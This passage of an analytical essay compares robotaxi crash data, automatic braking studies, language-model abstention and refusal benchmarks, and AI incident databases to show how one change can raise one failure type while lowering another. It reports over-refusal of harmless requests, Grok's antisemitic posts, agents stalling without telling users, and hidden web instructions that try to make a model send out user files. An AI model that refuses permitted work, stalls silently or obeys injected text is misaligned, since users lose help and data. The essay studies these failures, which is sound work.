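| Backing | 10.3 | no ADS crashes left |

Sideswipes went from more than twice the human share to about a third of it, although the cars' driving had not changed. The figure for backing crashes would have been particularly misleading. Waymo's total crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, so a backing share 10.3 times the human one would mean more than three times as many backing crashes per mile, even as other types fell. The comparison by mileage contains one backing crash, where the human rate would have produced between two and three.

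The sideswipe category also covers quite different events. According to Jang, the ADS vehicle was stationary in 65% of its same-direction sideswipes, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. If those percentages hold for the sideswipes that Teoh and colleagues counted, a stationary Waymo was hit in about six of them, against two or three expected at the human rate. So human drivers may have fewer sideswipes of this kind, even though they have many more overall.

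That calculation mixes two samples with different definitions, and the numbers are very small, so it can only suggest what to investigate. The result would make sense if robotaxis stop where other drivers do not expect them to. To test this, an analyst would need to separate crashes by what the ADS vehicle was doing as well as by how the vehicles collided.

### Turning, dawn and dusk

One study appears to have found opposite effects. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 accidents involving vehicles with an automated driving system or driver assistance to 35,113 accidents involving human-driven vehicles, mostly in California, and matched accidents that happened in similar conditions. The odds of an accident were lower for the automated vehicles in most scenarios, but 5.25 times higher at dawn or dusk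 and 1.98 times higher when turning.

Every vehicle in the data had been in an accident, so the odds also depend on when and where each group drives. If automated vehicles did 10% of their driving at dawn or dusk and human drivers did 2%, and both were equally safe per mile at every hour, accidents at dawn or dusk would also be 10% and 2% of their totals. The odds ratio would then be about 5.4, and matching on other conditions would not remove this difference. In their supplement, Abdel-Aty and Ding call the frequency of accidents per distance travelled crucial, but accident reports do not include it.

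The Insurance Institute's study had a similar gap. Waymo had 41% of its crashes in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Robotaxis may do a larger share of their driving at night than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage data by time of day, and they warn against interpreting the percentages as a difference in risk.

Abdel-Aty and Ding's result for turning seems to contradict Jang's finding that turn-across-path crashes were unusually rare, but the two studies measure different things. Abdel-Aty and Ding estimated the relative odds of an accident among matched scenarios, one of which was turning, and they included driver-assistance systems. Jang compared the mix of crash types among driverless vehicles only, and separated turns across another vehicle's path from other turns, such as pulling out into a road in front of someone. Automated vehicles could be better than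 human drivers at turning across another vehicle's path and worse at other turns. Jang does not try to reconcile the results case by case, and neither study has the number of turns each group made, the natural measure of exposure.

If the dawn and dusk result did reflect a real difference in risk, automation would have opposite effects in different lighting conditions. Automated vehicles would be safer than human drivers in daylight and more dangerous at dawn and dusk, whatever the type of crash. Neither a total nor a breakdown by crash type alone would show this.

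### Reductions of different sizes

The best evidence, from Waymo's driverless cars, shows reductions of different sizes and no established increase in any crash type. Rear-end crashes, angle crashes and sideswipes all fell by clear margins. Only the cyclist figure appears to show an increase, and newer injury data make a real one improbable. This pattern is closer to the road studies' results for wider medians than to their results for red-light cameras.

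A regulator who saw only Waymo's total crashes per mile would therefore have concluded correctly that the cars reduce crashes, but would have learned little about how. The 68% reduction combines a 91% fall in crashes where the car runs into the vehicle ahead with a much smaller and less certain fall in crashes where it is hit from behind. An engineer who wanted to prevent more crashes would look at the second type, and perhaps at how the car signals to the driver behind that it is about to stop.

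Other companies' cars may behave differently from Waymo's. Among the reportable driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, T-bone crashes made up 29% of Cruise's 41 crashes and 17% of Waymo's 64, while rear-end crashes made up 17% of Cruise's and 30% of Waymo's. These figures are again shares, and the two companies drove largely in different places and years, but the differences are still a reason not to assume that Waymo's results apply to automated driving in general.

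All of this evidence concerns crashes. The Waymo robotaxi that reportedly obstructed an ambulance in Austin could have caused harm without hitting anything. Human drivers block ambulances too, but an ADS that stops whenever it is unsure might do so more often, and the same caution could be part of why it crashes less. If so, automated driving would reduce crashes but increase obstructions, and none of these studies could detect that.

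## Opposite effects in language models and other software

A robotaxi that stops whenever it is uncertain may have fewer collisions but block more ambulances. Similarly, a chatbot that declines to answer whenever it is uncertain may give fewer wrong answers but refuse more often. Researchers can measure both effects in the chatbot by putting the same questions to the same model before and after a change. They then know the exposure exactly and can count every wrong answer and refusal without waiting for anyone to report them.

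### Readiness to answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran a controlled test of this kind on four models that were among the best in late 2025. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In the baseline condition, each model simply answered. In the other, the model answered each question twice and compared its two answers. If they agreed, it gave the first one. If not, it abstained (gave no answer). The shares below follow from the paper's reported scores.

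| Baseline → with double-check | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The double-check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5, but all four left more questions unanswered. Someone who counted both wrong and missing answers as failures would see Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rise from 29% to 39% and conclude that the double-check had made the model worse.

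Whether the double-check is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. With the double-check, Gemini 3 Pro gives 10 fewer correct answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, so its score rises if L is more than about 0.53. For the other three models, the threshold is between 0.2 and 0.4. If a wrong answer does half as much harm as a correct one does good, the double-check is roughly neutral for Gemini 3 Pro and worthwhile for the rest.

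An instruction can instead push a model to guess. When Kalai and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should guess if unsure, its share of correct answers rose from 37% to 46%. If it then answered every question, its share of wrong answers rose from 30% to 54%.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) changed the training instead. They trained small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for "I don't know". In one set of runs they varied only r. If p is the chance that an answer is right, answering earns p − (1 − p) on average, so it earns more than "I don't know" when p is above (1 + r)/2. The results for Qwen-3-4B follow this rule fairly well.

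| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays if p is above | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the model had nothing to gain by abstaining and never did. The first increase in the reward removed six wrong answers per hundred and almost no correct ones. The last removed about 17 wrong answers and nearly eight correct ones. The test set had only around 100 questions, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but the trend was the same at every step. A smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, stopped answering any questions when the reward reached 0.3. Before training, it got fewer than half the questions right, so answering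 everything would have earned it less reward than abstaining every time.

These changes move the confidence threshold below which the model abstains. If the model's knowledge stays the same, a higher threshold can remove wrong answers only by removing some correct ones too, unless the model's confidence perfectly separates correct answers from wrong ones. A change that improves the model's knowledge, or its ability to recognise gaps in that knowledge, can reduce both types of failure. In the same study, training on mathematics problems raised Granite's correct answers from 46% to 66% and cut its wrong answers from 54% to 34%, with almost no abstentions before or after. *KARL* (2026) describes a training method meant to teach a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge. Accuracy grew about as much as under training that rewards only correct answers, but the model continued to abstain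 far more often, so it gave fewer wrong answers for about the same number of correct ones.

### How the scoring rule picks the winner

When models differ in how readily they answer, the scoring rule can determine which looks best. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher, but if each wrong answer cancels a correct one, it scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

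*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) built this penalty into a benchmark of 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of all questions, so its index was around −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had lower accuracy, 36%, but the highest index, 4.8. A model that answered nothing would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

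Larger penalties for wrong answers further favour models that leave questions unanswered. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. GPT-4o ranked second on accuracy but sixth with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer. With a two-point penalty, Claude 3 Sonnet came first, although it had attempted only a quarter of the questions and ranked seventh on accuracy. All eight models had negative scores under both penalties, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have beaten them. Ravikumar therefore recommends publishing rankings for a range of penalties, so that a hospital and a quiz app can each use the ranking that reflects how serious a wrong answer would be for them.

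The disagreement between rules persisted into 2026. Before the benchmark was revised in October, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page showed GPT-6 Astra leading on the index, Claude Fable 5.1 on accuracy, and a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, on the share of its failures that were wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers the revised version, shows Claude Fable 5.2 leading on both the index (67) and accuracy (79%). Those scores imply that about 12% of its answers are wrong and 9% are partial or missing, compared with about 49% and 12% for GPT-5 a year earlier. Both types of failure have become rarer at the top of the ranking, even though the revision removed questions that had become too easy. However, the two models come from different companies and differ in far more than one deployment factor.

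A scoring rule must also define abstention. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests 17 AI agents on tasks, including some where the right course is not to act. In 17.8% of those runs, the agent took no critical action but did not tell the user it had stopped. The benchmark counts this as a failure because a silent stall gives the user nothing to act on. If it counted as a success, the agent Kimi K2.5 would gain 24 points on the main measure, and the new ranking of agents would have a rank correlation of 0.81 with the original. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) contains a more extreme case, in which two scores for the same version of the model OLMo 3 differed by 0.309, and 0.273 of that difference came from the methods used to identify abstentions.

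### Safety training and filters

The pharmacy's stricter filter traded wrong answers for refusals. Safety training involves a similar pair of failure types: harmful compliance, in which a model helps with a request it should refuse, and over-refusal, in which it refuses a harmless one. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains how the same training can affect both. Developers show a model harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model learns to associate refusal with the wording of those requests, some of which also occurs in harmless ones. One model refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that the reply might be discriminatory.

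That example comes from *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), which measured both failure types in 21 open-weight models (models anyone can download). The figures below are for OR-Bench, a test whose harmless requests resemble dangerous ones.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
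| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The two failure rates were practically uncorrelated across all 21 models (−0.03). Llama and DeepSeek look like two ends of a trade-off, but Qwen did better than Llama on both measures and Airavata did worse on both.

This does not show that stricter training leaves refusals of harmless requests unchanged, because the models also differ in how well they can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If every model became stricter, each might refuse more harmless requests and comply with fewer harmful ones while the correlation across models stayed at zero. A better test would change only the strictness of a single model, which Al Hasan and Biswas did not do. Their closest comparison is between generations of the same family. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmless requests on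 another test rose from 6.62% to 8.61%, while unsafe answers stayed below 0.12%, which left almost none for the extra refusals to prevent. In the Qwen family, unsafe answers fell slightly and refusals stayed low. The figures for unsafe answers are less reliable than those for refusals, because the two language models that graded the responses often disagreed about what was unsafe.

The trade-off is therefore at least partly avoidable. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* reports a training method that accounts for the misleading wording and balances resisting attacks with answering harmless questions better than earlier methods did.

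An average can also hide how much a filter lowers a model's performance in some subjects. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI handled the protective refusals of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Vals first let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer whatever Fable refused, and the combination scored 75.14% on an overall index. When Vals counted the refusals as failures, the index fell only to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. The filter would affect a biologist much more than an accountant, so the overall index would be a poor guide for the biologist. The test measures only how the refusals affect scores, not how much misuse they prevented.

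Incident reports tend to cover harmful outputs but not needless refusals. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X after the company had relaxed its filters. The episode was almost certain to enter a database because anyone could see and screenshot the posts, the system and its developer were easy to identify, and the harm was obvious without an investigation. The looser filters may also have spared many users a pointless refusal, but nobody would have reported that. Few of the refusals under the old filters would have entered a database either, because refusals seldom leave evidence of harm. Since the two failure types are so unequally likely to be reported, almost any relaxation of a filter would look like a pure loss in a database, and almost any tightening would look like a pure gain. A single episode also cannot show how much the filters contributed,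 because something else may have changed at the same time.

### Human review and over-reliance

Human review can catch a system's errors, but reviewers may also come to trust the system and approve errors that they would not have made themselves. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, set out a formula for the benefit:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure and the level of automation) × average severity

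Review reduces the middle term by giving someone a chance to stop a failure before it does damage. The paper's example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 before staff halted it. The paper estimates that a five-minute kill switch and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million. This estimate is based on an assumption that such controls would let only 15% of failures through, and the paper contains no measurements of how well reviewers perform.

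The formula also largely rules out an opposite effect, because it assumes that the level of automation does not change how often failures occur, so more review can only help. Srivastava and Sah mention earlier work that documented automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, in aviation, medicine and process control. A reviewer with this bias catches fewer errors but still does no worse than software acting alone. The main new risk of adding a reviewer is that they overturn a correct output.

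Over-reliance adds a type of failure that doesn't occur when people work alone. Suppose the pharmacy's staff used to answer 1,000 questions themselves and got 30 wrong. They now check the chatbot's drafts, 40 of which are wrong. They correct 25 of these, approve the other 15 and spoil five correct drafts. Errors fall from 30 to 20, so the new arrangement is safer overall, but three quarters of the remaining errors come from trusting a bad draft. To find out whether this happens in practice, a researcher would need to record the draft, the reviewer's decision and the right answer, but incident reports usually give only the final result.

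### Electronic prescribing

Researchers did measure errors in everyday work in an older case, hospital prescribing. In *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*, Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues (2012) audited patients' medication charts at two Australian hospitals before and after wards replaced paper prescriptions with software. Errors fell from 6.25 to 2.12 per admission at one hospital and from 3.62 to 1.46 at the other. Most of the reduction was in unclear and incomplete orders, which software can prevent by rejecting forms with missing fields.

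The software also contributed to errors that could not have happened without it, such as a doctor picking the wrong line from a drop-down menu. Westbrook and colleagues counted 0.73 of these system-related errors per admission at the first hospital and 0.51 at the second, about 35% of all the errors that remained.

The total correctly indicated that the software was worth keeping, since the old errors fell by far more than the new ones rose, but it would not have helped anyone fix the menus. The share-weighted formula from the crash models cannot account for a failure type that starts at zero, because it gives no weight to a type with no share of the original total. A rise from zero to 0.73 also cannot be expressed as a percentage. A hospital that kept using categories designed for paper charts might have filed a menu slip under "wrong drug" and not noticed that it was a new type of error.

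This is stronger evidence about real use than any of the language-model tests, because the auditors examined actual patients' charts rather than relying on staff to report their own mistakes. But it is a before-and-after comparison, so something else on the wards could have changed in the meantime.

### Access to the web and to documents

Letting a model look things up should reduce invented answers but introduce another type of failure. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically why a model that relies on memory invents answers. Under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training will invent answers to at least about 20% of questions about birthdays. Looking up the date removes the need to guess, and Kalai and colleagues list retrieval among the effective remedies.

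But a web page or email can contain text that an attacker wrote for the model to follow, such as a hidden instruction to send the user's files somewhere. A model that reads no outside material can't come across such text, so the rate of this failure starts at zero and can only rise, as with the menus.

The direction of each effect follows from how the systems work, but its size is much harder to establish. A researcher could count a model's factual errors on the same questions with and without web access. To count successful attacks, the researcher would have to decide how many of the pages should be hostile, and the true proportion depends on what attackers do and which sites people send their agents to. If a model follows 5% of hidden instructions, there will be one successful attack per 2,000 tasks when one in 100 tasks contains such an instruction, and one per 200,000 when one in 10,000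 does.

News coverage would probably distort this comparison, as in the Grok case. Reporters would cover a stolen mailbox but not a birthday that the chatbot looked up correctly, so a database could make web access look more dangerous than it is.

### Privacy, fairness and accuracy

In a broader review of trade-offs, Stanford HAI's AI Index reports an experiment by Kemmerzell and Schreiner, who trained image classifiers on four sets of face photographs and tried to improve one quality at a time. One method they tested was differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that nobody can identify an individual's data from the finished model. It improved privacy on all four sets but made the classifiers less fair and harder to explain, and accuracy fell by up to 33 percentage points in some configurations. There would be fewer failures of one type, leaks of personal data, and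 more of another, wrong classifications.

Wasif and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind when several hospitals trained a shared model to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. With stronger privacy protection, the model's accuracy was 14.8 points lower. Hospitals that had little data fared worst, with a 21.4% increase in the diagnoses the model missed. The hospitals could avoid some of this trade-off by using encryption instead of noise. Two such methods kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power.

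Stanford HAI lists among the chapter's highlights that training to improve one quality "consistently degraded others", but its own account of the face experiment is more mixed. Showing the classifiers altered versions of the photographs to make them more robust also made them more accurate and easier to explain, with only minor losses in privacy and fairness. The 33-point figure is the worst result among several configurations of an image classifier, so it is weak evidence of how privacy training would affect a chatbot.

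An effect can also reverse when a second factor changes. Ravikumar describes an experiment by Suleymanov and colleagues on how often a small language model, Qwen3-8B, revealed sensitive information. Letting the model reason step by step raised the leakage rate from 74% to 84%. When an extra stage flagged and rewrote sensitive passages, leakage was 47% without reasoning and 42% with it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the five-point difference may be due to chance. If it is real, an analyst who pooled deployments with and without the extra stage could find that reasoning raised leakage, lowered it or made no difference, depending on how many of each there were.

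### From test results to incidents

A test fixes the mix of requests, but real users send a different mix. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless requests on OR-Bench, 4.22% on a test that pairs safe and unsafe questions, and 2.80% on a test of ordinary prompts based on Wikipedia. Suppose a service built on this model receives a million requests, of which 1% are harmful. It would wrongly refuse about 110,000 harmless requests at the OR-Bench rate and about 28,000 at the Wikipedia-based test's rate. It would also give about 30 unsafe answers if the harmful requests resembled those on OR-Bench.

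These failures become incidents only if they do harm. A refusal does harm only if the person needed the answer and couldn't get it elsewhere, and a wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. Nobody has good figures for how likely either is, but we can predict the direction of an effect without them as long as those probabilities stay constant. If a double-check removes two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers, and the remaining ones are as likely to do harm as those it removed, it also removes two thirds of the incidents that wrong answers cause.

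That condition may well fail. The double-check catches answers that the model gives inconsistently, so the remaining errors are those it repeats consistently, and users may find these more convincing. Users may also switch from a chatbot that has become too cautious to a less careful one, and any resulting harm will be counted against the other product.

The controlled tests give good enough reason to expect that readiness to answer has opposite effects on incidents as well, because its effect on answers is large and appears in every model that Kalai and colleagues tested. It is reasonable to expect the same of safety filters, but that is based more on the mechanism than on measurement. For human review and web access, the expectation is based almost entirely on reasoning. None of the tests can show whether the extra refusals in use do more harm than the wrong answers they replace.

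## What incident reports can show without exposure data

Unlike controlled tests, incident reports come from ordinary use, where exposure is usually unknown and many failures are never recorded in a database. They can still show something about a deployment factor if they cover at least two failure types.

### What a recorded count contains

The number of incidents of type k in a database is the product of three quantities:

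recorded countₖ = exposure × reporting probabilityₖ × true rateₖ

Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations and causes harm with a wrong answer in one of every 10,000. If 20% of those cases are entered in a database, the database will contain 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.2 = 20 incidents. Twice as many conversations with half the rate of harm would also produce 20, as would twice the rate of harm with half the share of cases reported.

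To study a deployment factor, an analyst can divide each type's count with the factor by its count without it. This count ratio is also a product:

count ratioₖ = exposure growth × change in reportingₖ × change in rateₖ

Exposure growth is the exposure with the factor divided by the exposure without it. If both types of failure arise from the same use, exposure growth is the same for both, so it cancels when the analyst divides one count ratio by the other:

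count ratio_B ÷ count ratio_A = (change in reporting_B ÷ change in reporting_A) × (change in rate_B ÷ change in rate_A)

The probability that an incident is reported also cancels out of the comparison, but only if the factor changes that probability by the same proportion for both types. The two probabilities can be very different. If 50% of type A incidents and 1% of type B incidents enter the database both with and without the factor, the comparison is unaffected.

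Without exposure data, incident counts can show the ratio of the factor's two effects but not the direction of either. Suppose a database has 40 incidents of type A and 20 of type B without the factor, and 40 of type A and 80 of type B with it. The count ratios are 1 and 4, so B has grown fourfold relative to A. If reporting is the same in both cases, the effects on the true rates depend on how much exposure there was with the factor compared with without it.

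| Exposure growth | Rate of type A | Rate of type B |
|---|---|---|
| × 0.5 | × 2 | × 8 |
| × 1 | unchanged | × 4 |
| × 2 | × 0.5 | × 2 |
| × 8 | × 0.125 | × 0.5 |

The same 180 reports could occur whether the factor makes both failure types more common, makes both rarer, or makes one more common and the other rarer.

### How much exposure data is enough

If reporting did not change, a failure type's rate fell if exposure grew by a larger factor than its count, and rose if exposure grew by a smaller one. The effects on A and B are therefore opposite exactly when exposure grew by a factor between their count ratios, here 1 for A and 4 for B.

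An analyst can often tell whether two failure rates moved in opposite directions from a rough estimate of exposure. If use grew by a factor of 1.5 to 3, A became rarer and B more common. If it grew by a factor of 3 to 6, A's rate fell by at least two thirds, but B's could have risen or fallen. In the pharmacy example, the count ratios were 0.4 for wrong answers and 2.8 for refusals, so the rates moved in opposite directions if the number of conversations changed by any factor between those two values. Conversations doubled, which is well inside that range. With count ratios of 1 and 1.2, the analyst would need a much more precise exposure figure.

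Changes in reporting move the limits. If the factor also made people 50% more likely to report incidents of either type, exposure growth would have to be between 0.67 and 2.67 for the effects to be opposite. If the factor quadrupled reporting of B alone, the range would disappear, because reporting would explain the whole rise in B's count. An analyst who knows only that reporting of each type rose by between 0% and 50% can still be sure of opposite effects if exposure growth was between 1 and 2.67.

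Real data on automatic emergency braking show how the calculation works. These systems brake by themselves when a car is about to hit something. *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) links police crash reports to the mileage of individual vehicles. It comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with the US road-safety regulator.

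| | Without automatic braking | With automatic braking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 5,213 | 6,104 | 1.17 |
| Hit from behind | 10,502 | 25,925 | 2.47 |
| Miles driven (billions) | 23.7 | 66.8 | 2.82 |

Vehicles with automatic braking had more crashes of both types, but their mileage was higher by an even larger proportion. Per mile, they ran into other vehicles 58% less often and were hit from behind 12% less often. If they had driven only twice as many miles as the vehicles without automatic braking, the same counts would have meant that, per mile, they ran into others 41% less often but were hit from behind 23% more often. After adjusting for model year, state and other differences, PARTS estimated the reductions at 50% and 6%.

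### Assuming that one type is unaffected

Road-safety researchers rarely have mileage for individual vehicles. Quasi-induced exposure, the method Jang used for robotaxis, replaces mileage with the number of crashes that drivers did not cause. A driver hit from behind at a red light only had to be on the road, so a group of drivers with twice as many such crashes has probably driven about twice as much.

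*The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions* describes the usual measure, a group's share of at-fault drivers divided by its share of drivers not at fault. If young drivers make up 30% of at-fault drivers and 15% of those not at fault, the ratio is 2, so they cause about twice as many crashes as expected from how much they drive.

To evaluate a safety feature, researchers choose a control crash that the feature should not affect. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) uses being hit from behind as the control. With the counts above, the odds ratio for automatic braking is

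(6,104 ÷ 25,925) ÷ (5,213 ÷ 10,502) = 0.47

which suggests a 53% reduction in crashes where the car runs into the one ahead. This is the ratio of two effects again, with the added assumption that the effect on the control crash is zero. Under that assumption, the whole ratio belongs to the other crash type, which gives its direction as well as its size. The method worked well here. With the same adjustments, PARTS estimated a 48% reduction by quasi-induced exposure and 50% by mileage.

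The assumption fails if the feature changes the control crash. The 6% fall in being hit from behind is small, and in one version of the analysis it was indistinguishable from zero. But IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a larger effect in the other direction. Vehicles with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into others 50% less often, but others hit them from behind 20% more often. Quasi-induced exposure would overstate the first reduction as 58% (0.5 ÷ 1.2 = 0.42) and miss the increase in the second type, because the method assumes that increase is zero. The method can therefore hide the opposite effect that an analyst is looking for. Jang acknowledges this risk for robotaxis that brake abruptly.

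Control crashes can also happen in different places from the crashes under study. Cars tend to run off the road on fast rural roads, while rear-end crashes are more common elsewhere. A group that drives mostly in the countryside would have few control crashes for its mileage, so its rate of running off the road would look too high. PARTS warns that the control may work less well for crashes where cars run off the road.

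A third problem arises because road-safety records often include only severe crashes. The method treats drivers who were not at fault as a random sample of everyone on the road, an assumption that *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (2016) calls questionable. Suppose a drug makes people drive more slowly. For the same amount of driving, the severe crashes they cause fall from 100 to 80, while the severe crashes in which they are not at fault fall from 100 to 50, because lower speeds make many of these too minor to be recorded. The ratio of at-fault to not-at-fault crashes rises from 1 to 1.6, so the drug appears to increase drivers' risk of causing a severe crash by 60%, although it reduces that risk by 20%.

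*Magnitude of selection bias in road safety epidemiology, a primer* (Dufournet, 2018) modelled the bias from selecting crashes by severity, using hypothetical values for alcohol and cannabis. The true effect differed from the estimate by a factor of up to five, and the estimate could have the wrong direction when the drug reduced speed. AI incident databases also select by severity, since they normally require harm or near harm. A deployment factor that makes failures of the control type less harmful would keep some of them out of the database and distort the comparison in the same way.

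Researchers can partly test the assumption that victims are a random sample of drivers. *Statistical methods to support induced exposure analyses of traffic accident data* suggests tabulating two-vehicle crashes by the at-fault driver's group and the victim's group. If the assumption holds, young drivers should make up the same share of victims whether the at-fault driver was young or old. A large difference would suggest that young people mostly drive at the same times and places as each other.

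An AI company could use the method if it had a suitable control, meaning a type of failure that the deployment factor doesn't affect. The pharmacy's stricter filter for medical questions should not affect how often the chatbot gives the wrong opening hours. If complaints about opening hours rose from 50 to 100, use probably doubled, which would mean that the rate of wrong medical answers fell to 0.2 times its earlier level and the rate of wrongful refusals rose to 1.4 times. The pharmacy would need its own complaint records, because wrong opening hours would rarely count as an AI incident.

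### Related designs in medicine and drug safety

Epidemiologists have several study designs that use only people who had the outcome. One is responsibility analysis, which tests whether drivers with a medical condition are at fault in an unusually large share of their crashes. The supplement to *Syncope and subsequent traffic crash*, a study of drivers who had fainted, illustrates this with a hypothetical population of 100,000, of whom 1% have a disease. If those people drive half as far as everyone else, they have fewer at-fault and not-at-fault crashes, but the odds ratio for being at fault stays the same. This holds only if driving less does not change the chance of being at fault in a crash.

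Drug regulators collect many reports of suspected side effects but often do not know how many patients took each drug. They can still calculate a proportional reporting ratio, which divides the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction by the same share for all other drugs. If liver injury appears in 15% of the reports about one drug and 5% of the reports about all others, the ratio is 3. The drug may cause liver injury unusually often, or it may cause liver injury as often as other drugs do but produce about 70% fewer reports of everything else. Regulators therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate, not as an estimate of risk.

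The self-controlled case series can also show direction. It takes people who had the outcome, such as a fall, and compares their periods on a drug with their periods off it. Because the length of each period is known, the researcher can calculate a rate for each. A person's fixed characteristics, such as age at the start or a chronic illness, affect both rates.

A company could adapt this design by switching a chatbot's filter between strict and loose in alternate weeks. Use and reporting habits would be about the same under both settings, so exposure growth would be close to 1 and the count ratios would approximate the changes in the true rates. Public databases rarely allow this comparison because press reports seldom include the filter setting at the time of the incident.

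### Falling shares of AI incidents

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts AIID's incidents by type of risk. The share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation has risen every year since 2022. These trends alone don't establish that AI systems have become more reliable or that criminals have become more active.

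A failure type's share of incidents can fall while its count rises. AIID's total rose from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, so a type's count fell only if its share dropped by more than about 36% of its 2024 value. Suppose capability failures fell from 30% of incidents in 2024 to 22% in 2025, while fraud rose from 20% to 28%. The count of capability failures would still have risen from about 70 to 80, and the count of fraud incidents from about 47 to 101.

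| | Share, 2024 | Share, 2025 | Count, 2024 | Count, 2025 | Count ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability failures | 30% | 22% | 70 | 80 | 1.14 |
| Fraud | 20% | 28% | 47 | 101 | 2.18 |

Capability failures' share of the total would have fallen by more than a quarter, while their count rose by 14%. If people used AI systems 50% more in 2025, the number of reported failures per use would have fallen by 24%. If journalists had also become a third less likely to cover such failures, because a chatbot's mistakes were no longer news, the actual number of failures per use would have risen by 14%.

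Both the total number of incidents in AIID and the share involving fraud rose from 2024 to 2025, so AIID recorded more fraud incidents in 2025. That increase doesn't show whether fraud became more common per attempt or per person exposed to it.

An analyst could not use the count ratios in this example, 1.14 and 2.18, as limits on exposure growth. Capability failures arise when people use AI for ordinary tasks, while fraud depends on how many people criminals target. These two kinds of exposure can grow at different speeds, so they do not cancel. Reporting may also have changed more for one type than the other. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of the incidents in the Tracker. A fake video of a celebrity gives a journalist something to show, unlike a poor answer to a routine question.

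The share of intentional incidents has also risen every year since 2021, but this is only weak additional evidence because it overlaps with the fraud trend. Fraud is intentional, and according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, most incidents attributed to malicious actors in the last three years are frauds, scams or targeted attacks.

### Where incidents drop out

The biases at the six stages of the reporting funnel multiply, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, so modest differences at each stage can produce a very large difference overall. The invented percentages below illustrate this for harmful failures of the pharmacy's chatbot.

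| Stage | Wrong answer | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone notices the harm | 80% | 40% |
| Attribution: someone recognises that AI was involved | 60% | 20% |
| Recording: someone makes a record, and it survives | 80% | 50% |
| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | 25% | 10% |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | 50% | 50% |
| Scope: the event fits the database's definition | 90% | 50% |
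| Reporting probability | 4.3% | 0.1% |

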